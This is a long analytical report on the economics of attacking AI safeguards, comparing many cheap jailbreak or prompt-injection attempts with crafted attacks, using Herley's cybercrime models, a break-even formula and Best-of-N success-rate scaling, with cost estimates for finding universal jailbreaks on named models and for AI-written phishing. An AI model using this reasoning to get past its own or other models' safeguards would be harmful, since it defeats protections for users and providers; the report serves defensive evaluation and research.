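# When attackers on AI systems choose volume over sophistication

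## What counts as volume and what counts as sophistication

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help writing malware or building a weapon, and add further checks. Some people try to get past these safeguards. They may want an answer the model would normally refuse to give, or to turn another person's AI assistant against its owner. An attempt is one request or message that someone sends to try to get past a safeguard. The yield is the share of attempts, or of targets reached, that give the attacker what they wanted.

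An attacker with limited resources can either send many low-effort attempts, each unlikely to succeed (a volume attack), or put skill, research or computer search into an attack before using it (a crafted attack). "Volume" and "sophistication" each cover several things, so an attack can be sophisticated in one sense and crude in another.

### The safeguards around a model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, form a layer around the model and screen its traffic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that runs one classifier on every request and another on the request and the answer together. Either can block the exchange, and both log the incident.

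Real systems have more layers than this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges the content and can block the response. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The margin catches more attacks but also causes needless refusals for ordinary users.

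Refusals and classifiers mostly deal with the current conversation, while account enforcement uses a longer record. OpenAI may move a suspicious account to stricter refusals, restrict its access to some capabilities, or suspend or ban it, and repeated attempts can themselves count as evidence. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 and 36,000 appeals, of which the company upheld about 1,500. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back. Developers also patch their systems, and the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found attacks.

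A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behavior. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever has it can keep reusing it.

In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the system. OpenAI calls this "indirect" injection and uses "direct" injection for cases where a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Here, "prompt injection" means only the indirect form. A jailbreaker usually needs an account with the provider and can lose it, while someone who plants text on a web page needs no account because the victim's assistant reads the text there.

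### Three kinds of volume

Volume can mean many attempts at one goal. For example, someone who wants an answer that a model refuses to give might reword the request twenty times and stop when a version works. Developers' tests often count volume this way. OpenAI scores some of its jailbreak tests by "attacker budget", where a model given a budget of n attempts passes only if it resists all n. In prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate (here, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario works) was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

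A jailbreaker who rewords a request bears most of the burden of failure. Each refusal takes up their time, may incur a usage fee, and adds to the record against their account. To include the effect of that record, Clymer and colleagues propose an evaluation in which testers who would have lost an account may carry on, but the developer adds to their score the time a real attacker would need to get a new one.

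Sending one attack text to many targets has different economics. Suppose an attacker writes a hidden instruction once and places it on many web pages, where AI assistants read it 10,000 times. Writing the text is a fixed cost, and the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more attempt, is close to nothing. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the newer model resisted 99.79% of the time and the older one 96.23%. If those rates held on the open web, 10,000 readings would give the attacker about 21 successes against the newer model and 377 against the older. They may well not hold, since an automated attacker built for the purpose produced the test attacks and a crude text would probably do worse. The failures hardly matter to the attacker, because the assistants' operators pay for the computing that reads and rejects the text, and the attacker has no account to lose.

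Volume can also come from many people who each make a few attempts. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, 13.4% had tried to jailbreak a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2% to explore its boundaries and 13.2% to get specific information, with some people giving more than one reason. A thousand people who each try three times produce as many attempts as one persistent attacker who tries 3,000 times, but each account shows only three failures. A ban threshold that would stop the persistent attacker may therefore miss all of them. Each person spends only a few minutes and may enjoy it, while the provider pays to screen all 3,000 messages. If the provider tightens its classifiers in response, they may also block harmless requests from other users.

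These kinds of volume mix in practice. A member of the crowd may post a prompt that works, and thousands of strangers may then send it to several models. It is therefore hard to tell from the number of attempts alone who is attacking or what would make them stop.

### Three meanings of sophistication

An attack's sophistication can mean the complexity of its text, the effort that went into building it, or its effectiveness, meaning how often it works and how much it unlocks. Complexity is the most visible of the three. A long prompt with role-play, encodings and nested instructions looks sophisticated, and researchers can measure this complexity in records of real conversations. Some recent attacks had some of these qualities but not others.

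In June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, with an elaborate method in which several AI agents did the prompting. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the complex method achieved very little.

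The same month brought a very simple bypass of the same model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that the bypass unlocked little, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

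Effort is the hardest of these to see because it leaves no mark on the finished text. A tester might spend two months trying 4,000 rewordings of a refused request on a model, and the only one that gets through might be a polite twelve-word question. Anyone who came across it later would take it for a beginner's prompt and could copy it in seconds, without repeating the tester's work.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks scores these things separately. Its "discoverability" score is zero for a technique that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Its "ease of weaponization" score is high if an attacker who already has the technique can use it with little skill or effort. Two further scores, for capability gain and breadth, cover what the technique unlocks. The twelve-word question would score near the top on ease of weaponization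 from the start, but near the bottom on discoverability until someone published it.

Some real attacks are similarly hard to find but easy to use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards across companies, mentions universal adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker can append to many different requests. Finding one takes a computationally intensive automated search, in which a program repeatedly tries a string, measures the effect and adjusts. The strings are short but not plain, since they tend to look like gibberish. Developers also run large searches. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack.

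Effort can at least be measured as time. By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, an increase that testing only whether a jailbreak exists would have missed.

More effort does not reliably make an attack more effective. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the attack that took the least effort was also the most effective against the newest model. "Sophisticated" can describe how much effort an attack takes or how well it works. Effort is the relevant meaning for an attacker's budget, because it is what the attacker spends in the hope of getting an effective attack.

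### What attackers want

How much an attacker will pay for a higher yield depends on what a success is worth to them and how many they need.

| Goal | What a success looks like | Is one enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or forbidden content | An answer the model normally refuses | Yes |
| Fraud | A victim who pays, or an assistant that hands over money or data | Rarely, since most targets yield nothing |
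| Resale of access | A jailbroken model that keeps working for customers | No |
| Copying a model | Answers that can serve as training data for another model | No, it takes a great many |
| Help with severe harm | Usable assistance with a weapon or a major cyberattack | Usually not, with exceptions |

Fraud that uses a model has two stages that are easy to confuse: getting the model to write a deceptive message and sending that message to people. The scammer may need to get past the model's safeguards only once, because one good template can go to a million people. High volume comes later, when the scammer sends the message out to find victims. Prompt injection merges the two stages, because the target is the assistant that reads the message.

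People who resell access to an unrestricted model need it to work reliably, because a customer who pays for it will leave if it starts refusing. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts in the wild, already found people packaging prompts with models and offering the result as a service on websites. Someone copying a model may not need a jailbreak, because each question can be harmless, but they have to collect enough answers before the provider notices the pattern.

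Severe harm is the least clear case. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one layer of defense, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If so, a method that works one time in fifty is impractical, because the attacker would need about fifty attempts at every step, and each attempt adds to the record on the account. In cybersecurity, however, one answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could do great damage on its own. Anthropic's scale allows a higher severity rating for such an output even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

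### More attempts or better ones

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, by the security researcher Cormac Herley, lays the groundwork for explaining when a rational attacker should make more attempts instead of better ones. It deals with financially motivated crime against ordinary internet users. These attackers have finite gains and costs above zero, and they must make a profit on average. Above all, their techniques must scale. Herley calls an attack scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Many technically possible attacks fail this test, so a financially motivated attacker should not use them.

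*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment on Google's Gemini models in which an attacking AI had ten turns per request and was told after each turn whether it had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the model. In initial experiments, adapting to this feedback gave no advantage over repeating the opening attempt ten times independently. The researchers then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, two tries at the original 20% would succeed 36% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, and the attacker can reuse the improved instructions on every later request. The better choice depends on the resources needed for another try and for the improvement, and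 on how often the attacker will use the improved instructions.

"Rational" may be too strong a word for many attackers. Someone who jailbreaks for fun does not see the time spent as a loss, and a terrorist is not seeking profit. Attackers also seldom know precisely how much their attacks yield.

The argument can hold even if nobody calculates which methods are worth the effort. People repeat and copy the methods that are and drop the ones that aren't, so the methods in common use can come to look well chosen. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) includes this kind of copying in a simplified model of user behavior. Novices pick a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes on a public site, and experienced users follow whatever is gaining votes fastest. Those behaviors are assumptions, but *Do Anything Now* documented the spread of real prompts, which usually started on Reddit or Discord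 and reached dedicated websites about 23 days later on average.

Defenders also notice prompts that are widely copied. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched the exact texts of widely circulated jailbreaks, so they adapted public jailbreaks for their tests instead of reusing them word for word. The idea behind a prompt can therefore remain useful after a particular wording is blocked. On Discord, people sharing jailbreak prompts explicitly asked others to keep them off public platforms to avoid detection.

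## The cost condition that favors many crude attempts

In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley writes the condition that attacks must make a profit on average as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average includes failed attacks, and C includes the cost of everything the attacker has to do, including finding victims and turning access into money.

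Turning access into money is often harder than getting it. Someone who steals a bank password can start a transfer, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", a person who receives the transfer and forwards the money in a way that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce, so the thief runs short of mules long before running short of passwords.

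Herley argues that even a cheap online attack must cost something, because otherwise criminals would attack everyone continuously and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. Even a tiny cost per target matters when most targets yield nothing.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets raises the total cost by much less than double, or C(2N) ≪ 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets. One example is phishing, the sending of emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious links. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a talk by Herley, explained that once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. In a non-scalable attack, twice as many targets cost twice as much. This includes any attack that takes human effort for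 each target, such as finding out where someone went to high school to answer a security question.

Herley counts only a minority of attack types as scalable, but those are the ones that nearly every internet user sees. However, a message to millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts competitors.

To compare the two kinds, Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), gives a mass attacker and a targeted attacker the same budget. Each attacker's reward is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield and V is the average value taken from each victim. With the subscript s for the scalable attack and n for the non-scalable one, the targeted attacker does at least as well only if

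Yₙ / Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ / Nₙ) × (Vₛ / Vₙ)

The left side is the targeted attacker's advantage in yield. It has to match the mass attacker's advantage in reach divided by the targeted attacker's advantage in value per victim. If the mass attack reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted victims are worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attack needs ten times the yield. Herley calls the boundary between winning and losing combinations the profit frontier.

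A mass attack can reach far more people than a targeted attack on the same budget. Researchers observed one spam campaign from inside the network sending it. The campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost about $2,800. With that budget, a targeted attacker who spends an hour on each person, at the US minimum wage of $7.25, can attack 386 people. The mass attack reaches about 907,000 times as many. If victims are worth the same to both attackers, the targeted attacker needs a yield about 907,000 times as high to earn as much.

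Whether that is possible depends on the mass attacker's yield. For this spam, which advertised pharmaceuticals, the yield was about 8 in 100 million. Multiplied by 907,000, that is 7%, or 28 buyers among the 386 people. Persuading one person in fourteen with an hour-long sales pitch is hard but conceivable, and Herley allows for the possibility. For spam that infected computers through fake greeting cards, the yield was 3.8 in a million. Multiplying that by 907,000 gives more than three successes per person attacked, so no targeted attacker with that budget could match it.

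Targeted attackers also tend to do worse over time. Mass attacks create a glut of stolen goods, such as hijacked computers and passwords, so prices fall. A mass attacker can respond by attacking more people at little extra cost, but an hour of targeted work still costs the same.

### How much personalization may cost

A mass attacker could also try to improve the yield a little without giving up scale, for example by adding a personal detail to each email. Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing emails succeeded with 16% of recipients and targeted ones with 72%, or 4.5 times the rate.

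The spam campaign earned $2,800 from 350 million emails, or $0.000008 per email. If personalization multiplied the yield by 4.5, each email would earn $0.000036, so personalization is worth paying for only if it adds less than $0.000028 to the cost of an email. (A slide summary of Herley's paper puts the limit slightly lower, at $0.00002.) At minimum wage, $0.000028 buys about 14 milliseconds of work, so a person can't do any of the personalizing.

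Language models can do this work without a person. According to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), generating a phishing email from a target's social media posts costs between $0.002 and $0.004, which is still 70 to 140 times the limit from Herley's example.

However, 4.5 may be the wrong multiplier. When a generic email already fools 16% of people, a better one can fool at most about six times as many. Spam that almost everyone ignores could improve by a larger factor. At $0.003 per email, personalization would have to multiply the campaign's yield by about 376 to pay for itself, and even then only three recipients in 100,000 would buy anything.

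Some evidence, however, suggests that extra personalization does less than Herley assumed. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judged AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personalization. Their odds of saying they would open the link rose by about 28% per level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But the experiment compared degrees of personalization in targeted emails, and it measured what people said they would do.

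*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) gives a much more favorable estimate for the attacker. The researchers sent real emails to 101 participants. About 54% of those who got a personalized email written entirely by AI clicked the link, compared with 12% of those who got a generic one. The AI email cost about four cents to produce. The researchers assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate taken from legitimate marketing. Including $16,120 to develop the system, they estimated that an attacker in a low-wage country would break even at 10,213 targets. That number fell to 2,859 with a conversion rate of 7.9% and rose to 54,123 with a rate of 0.6%.

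The two calculations differ mainly in how much a generic email earns. Under Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions, one recipient in 370 loses money and the average generic email earns about 37 cents, roughly 46,000 times as much as an email in the spam campaign. At 37 cents per email, spending a few cents to multiply the yield by more than four is worthwhile. But the estimate probably makes the attack look more profitable than it would be, because the participants had signed up for a study and the estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

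Heiding and colleagues also found that generic phishing loses money, but they counted 15 minutes of labor for every generic email. A spammer writes the text once and sends it to millions, so this result doesn't show that mass attacks lose money.

### Value that is concentrated and visible

If targeted attackers can't make up the whole difference through yield, they have to find richer victims. This works only if a few targets are worth much more than the rest and the attacker can tell which ones they are.

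Suppose that 1,000 people each have $100 to steal. Choosing targets carefully doesn't help an attacker, because each success yields at most $100. Now suppose that one of them has $100,000 and the others have nothing. An attacker who knows who has the money can take it all with one successful attack, while one who doesn't has to attack about 500 people on average to reach the right one, even if every attack works.

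Many kinds of value are very concentrated. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker seeking wealth should ignore almost everyone. Herley gives this as one reason why so many people with poor security come to no harm.

Recognizing the valuable targets is harder. Suppose a fraction d of people are viable targets, meaning an attack on them would succeed and turn a profit, and a fraction T of attacks must succeed for the attacker to make money overall. The attacker then needs clues that are about T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the clues must be about 500 times as common among viable targets. A person's job or the area they live in is unlikely to be that informative.

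The difficulty grows quickly as viable targets become rarer. If a set of clues is right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is viable, Bayes' theorem implies that the same clues are right only about 0.9% of the time when one in 100,000 is viable. (Herley gives 0.09%, using an approximation that fails when the starting probability is as high as 90%.) Attackers also need many past victims to learn which clues matter, and they can't easily find those victims without the clues.

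Mass attackers avoid this problem by attacking everyone, but they must then accept the average result. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that security is only as strong as its weakest link when one person faces one determined attacker, but not when a population faces a mass attacker. Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account for every million people. Because most customers choose other passwords, looking up a million dogs' names costs far more than that one account is worth, and the careless customer is safe.

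Attackers on AI systems can be in either position. Someone who hides instructions on a public web page faces the average resistance of all the assistants that read it. An attacker who wants a single forbidden answer can look for the weakest link by trying several companies' models until one produces it. Timm and colleagues warn about this because the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold between companies in their tests.

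AI may also weaken the trade-off between reach and effort that Herley's argument depends on. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out that ransomware treats all victims alike, encrypting their files and demanding payment, because studying each victim has been too expensive. They gave a language model the emails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, so in 2025 the attack was still too expensive to use widely. But prices were falling fast. A small model that cost less than a hundredth of the original GPT-4's launch price was better at finding passwords in the same emails. Once software can cheaply work out what each victim has to lose, an attacker can break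 in without knowing beforehand what is valuable there.

### A break-even formula for attacks on AI models

Herley compares attacks on many people with attacks on a few, but a jailbreaker often has only one target and must choose between trying again and building a better attack. The formula below extends Herley's reasoning to that choice. The derivation is new to this report, and its numbers are invented.

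Let c be the cost of one crude attempt and p its chance of success. A volume attacker needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so each success costs

c / p

A crafted attacker first pays a fixed cost F to develop the attack and then c′ for each use, which works with probability p′. If the attack produces m successes before the provider patches it, each success costs

F / m + c′ / p′

Setting the two equal gives the break-even number of successes, m* = F / (c/p − c′/p′). Crafting is cheaper when m is larger than m*. If c/p is no larger than c′/p′, crafting is never cheaper, because each crude success costs no more than a success with the finished attack.

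Researchers already use the first expression. *TRACE* (2026), a work on multi-turn jailbreaks, defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average budget spent on a goal divided by the success rate. Another proposed measure, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), depends less on cost. It scores a successful attack between 0.8 and 1 depending on how many steps the attack took, so one that uses its whole budget loses at most a fifth of its score. That may be reasonable for ranking attacks, but for someone who pays for every attempt, an attack that takes ten times as many attempts is ten times as expensive.

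For the base case, suppose every attempt costs one cent (c = c′ = $0.01). A crude attempt works one time in a thousand (p = 0.001) and a crafted one works half the time (p′ = 0.5), but the crafted attack costs $5,000 to develop. The volume attacker pays an average of $10 per success. The crafted attacker pays an average of two cents per success plus a share of the $5,000, and matches the volume attacker's total cost at about 501 successes.

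| Change from the base case | Cost per success by volume | Break-even number of successes, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 501 |
| p rises to 0.01 | $1 | 5,102 |
| p falls to 0.0001 | $100 | 50 |
| F falls to $500 | $10 | 50 |
| F rises to $50,000 | $10 | 5,010 |

The number of successes before a patch, m, matters just as much. If the crafted attack works only once before the provider patches it, that success costs $5,000.02. With 50 successes, each costs about $100. With 5,000, each costs $1.02, roughly a tenth of the volume attacker's cost.

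So volume is the better choice when attempts are cheap, when the safeguard lets a small but steady share of them through, and when a crafted attack is expensive to build or won't last. It is also the better choice for an attacker who needs only a few successes, in which case m is the number wanted. In the base case, an attacker who wants ten answers pays about $100 by volume and just over $5,000 by crafting, even if the provider never patches.

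The crafted attack's yield, p′, has little effect. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 saves the attacker one cent per success. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05 adds 18 cents and moves the break-even point from 501 to 510. When attempts are this cheap, an attacker who already has an attack that works one time in twenty has little reason to perfect it, unless failures have some other consequence, such as a ban.

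Stronger safeguards can push attackers toward crafting. If the provider cuts p, the chance that a crude attempt succeeds, from 0.001 to 0.0001, each success through volume costs ten times as much, and an attacker who expects 100 successes does better to craft an attack. The provider is still better off, since this attacker's cheapest option now costs about $50 per success instead of $10.

How long a crafted attack keeps working depends partly on how the target gets patched. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, study attacks on ordinary software, where the number of vulnerable machines shrinks gradually as owners install updates. A company that runs its own AI model can patch it for all users at once, so a jailbreak may stop working everywhere on the same day. If a provider notices a new jailbreak immediately and blocks it within 24 hours, an attacker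 in the base case needs a success about every three minutes to reach 501 before the block. An attacker who uses the jailbreak rarely may go unnoticed for longer, but will also accumulate successes more slowly.

F varies widely between models. For requests about weapons and cyberattacks, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With the other base-case numbers unchanged, an attacker would recover $58 after about six successes and $278 after about 28. These estimates are for an attacker who already has the researchers' tools, and F would be higher for someone without them.

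An attacker may also spend F and get nothing. If one project in four leads to a working attack, the expected fixed cost per working attack is $20,000 and the break-even point rises to about 2,004 successes. A volume attacker risks one cent at a time and can stop at any point.

A volume attack on a chatbot usually isn't scalable in Herley's sense, because doubling the number of attempts doubles the cost. Volume wins in the base case because each attempt costs one cent, which is small compared with the cost of crafting a sophisticated attack. Prompt injection on a public web page is closer to spam, because the cost per attempt, c, is almost zero.

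The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Some requests are much harder than others, so repeated attempts at the hardest ones can cost far more than c/p.

### Attackers who don't fit the assumptions

Herley's profit condition applies to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues list other motives for attacks, including curiosity, ideology and national security. If an attacker puts no limit on what success is worth, the condition doesn't rule out any attack. The break-even formula depends less on motive because it compares the costs of two ways to get the same result. A spy agency that would pay any price still has some reason to prefer the cheaper way, although speed and secrecy may matter more to it.

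Allodi and colleagues don't specify the unit of revenue, so rewards can include "kudos" on hacker forums as well as money. This can favor sophistication over volume for a jailbreaker who wants admiration, because a clever new method may earn more of it than another rewording of an old one.

Many people also don't put a price on their spare time. If each attempt in the base case takes a minute to type, a success takes about 17 hours on average. At the US minimum wage, those hours add $121, which raises the cost of a success by volume to about $131 and lowers the break-even point to about 38. A hobbyist who doesn't count those hours still sees a cost of $10, but may not count the hours spent on crafting either. If nearly all of F is unpaid time, F falls to almost nothing and crafting is cheaper from the first success. Leaving out the value of time therefore makes both methods cheaper, and the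 hobbyist may choose whichever is more fun.

The profit from handwritten phishing also depends on local wages. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human expert who writes phishing emails by hand loses about $23 an hour after subtracting an average US wage, even at the highest conversion rate. With an average Russian wage, the same work makes a profit of about $6 an hour.

Attackers' skill varies just as much. An expert who can build the crafted attack for $500 needs only about 50 successes for it to become cheaper than crude attempts, while a beginner may be unable to build it at any price. But if the expert publishes the attack, the beginner can copy it with no fixed cost and pay two cents per success, compared with $10 for crude attempts. Until the provider blocks the attack, copying it is cheaper than either building it or making crude attempts.

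Finally, some successes are worth more than others. If the crafted attack in the base case lasts for 100 successes, each costs about $50, compared with $10 by volume. The crafted attack is still the better investment if each of its successes is worth at least $40 more, perhaps because the model gives a complete answer instead of a fragment. In prompt injection, the value depends on what the hijacked assistant can do. An assistant that can make payments is worth much more to a thief than one that only summarizes articles, but someone who hides text on a public page usually can't tell which kind will read it. Hiding the same text in an invoice sent to a company's accounts department costs more per target but gives the attacker a better idea of what the assistant can access.

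## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with repeated attempts, even when each attempt is unlikely to work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. After 90 attempts, the chance that it has worked at least once is about 60%.

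The formula holds for a single request whose p stays fixed, but researchers usually measure success across a set of harmful requests. They make up to N attempts at each request and report the share for which at least one attempt worked, called the attack success rate after N attempts, or ASR(N). When some requests are harder than others, putting the average p into the formula overstates ASR(N), often by a lot.

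Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half of the requests and never works on the other half, so its average success rate is 10% per attempt. If every request had a 10% chance, an attacker who tried each one 100 times would succeed on 99.997% of them. With the uneven rates, the attacker succeeds on only half, nearly all of them within the first 20 attempts, and wastes every attempt at the rest.

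### Requests of unequal difficulty

Real requests don't fall into two neat groups. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average p is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, as they often found for common jailbreak methods, many requests have a p close to zero. Averaging over the distribution gives

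ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the beta function, the integral of x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1) from 0 to 1. When N is large, the share of requests still unbroken is close to a constant times N^(−α). This is a power law, and it falls much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. If α is 0.5, the attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests.

The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, which keeps the average at 10% per attempt. With these values, p is about 5% for the median request and below 1% for nearly a quarter of requests. Each attempt costs one cent.

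| Attempts at each request | ASR if all requests are alike | ASR with unequal requests | Chance that the next attempt at an unbroken request works | Price of the next success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 8.3% | $0.12 |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 3.3% | $0.30 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 0.48% | $2.10 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 0.05% | $20.10 |

The last two columns apply to the requests that vary in difficulty. Each failure is evidence that the request is a hard one. After N failures, the average chance that the next attempt works is α / (α + β + N), which is 1 in 210 for N = 100. If all requests were equally difficult, a success would cost ten cents on average no matter how many attempts had already failed.

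Suppose an attacker has 100 of these unequal requests and tries each one up to 100 times, stopping when it succeeds. That takes about 3,400 attempts in total and yields about 80 answers for $34. Raising the limit to 1,000 yields about 14 more answers and costs another $89. An attacker who will accept any 80 answers is therefore better off using volume and giving up early on requests that keep failing. But if the attacker needs one particular answer and it is hard to get, the case for crafting an attack is much stronger than one would expect from the average success rate.

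### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how success grows with repeated attempts on the leading models of the time. For each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, a program made small random changes to the characters, sent the altered request to the model and checked the answer. It repeated this with new random changes until it got a harmful answer or had made 10,000 attempts. The program doesn't use its failures to guide later attempts, so this is close to a pure volume attack.

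When the researchers made each request once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. When they tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, the rates rose to 78% for Claude and 50% for Gemini, and GPT-4o reached 89%. An open model with "circuit breakers", a defense designed to withstand jailbreaks, reached 52%.

Much of the success came within the first 100 attempts, which were enough to get harmful answers to 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o run cost $9, or about 11 cents per success if that price covers all 159 requests. The researchers set a low bar for success, though, counting any answer that contained relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. They had also turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

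Across models, the results roughly followed the curve

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of unbroken requests, so this is nearly the same power law as before, with b in the role of α. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

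When the researchers also crafted the requests, by adding a prefix from another jailbreak method to each one, they needed 274 attempts instead of about 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising here because the chance that all N attempts at a single request fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this shrinks exponentially as N grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this against Hughes and colleagues' data and found that individual requests did behave this way, even though the average across requests followed a power law.

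The difference comes from the very hard requests. By the thousandth attempt, the easy requests have all succeeded, and most of the rest have a per-attempt chance of success, p, of about one in a thousand or less. How fast success grows from there depends on how many requests have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

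This also explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception, with attack success rising faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to this model succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

Knowing the distribution makes it easier to predict how often large attacks succeed. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. But α and β describe one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of these has to measure α and β again.

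Biroli (September 2026) disputes in *Escaping Alignment* that the curve is a clean power law. Biroli's "trap model" borrows from the physics of glass, where particles escape from traps of varying depth. Each request has a barrier E, and an altered version of the request succeeds with an average probability of e^(−E). The barriers follow a bell curve across requests. This gives fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution would, so the exponent rises slowly with more attempts.

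The difference is small at first and large later. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the formula predicts that about 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law that kept the formula's exponent at 100 attempts, about 0.5, would leave 3.7% unbroken after 10,000, about nine times as many. If Biroli is right, the last successes take considerably fewer attempts than the Beta model implies.

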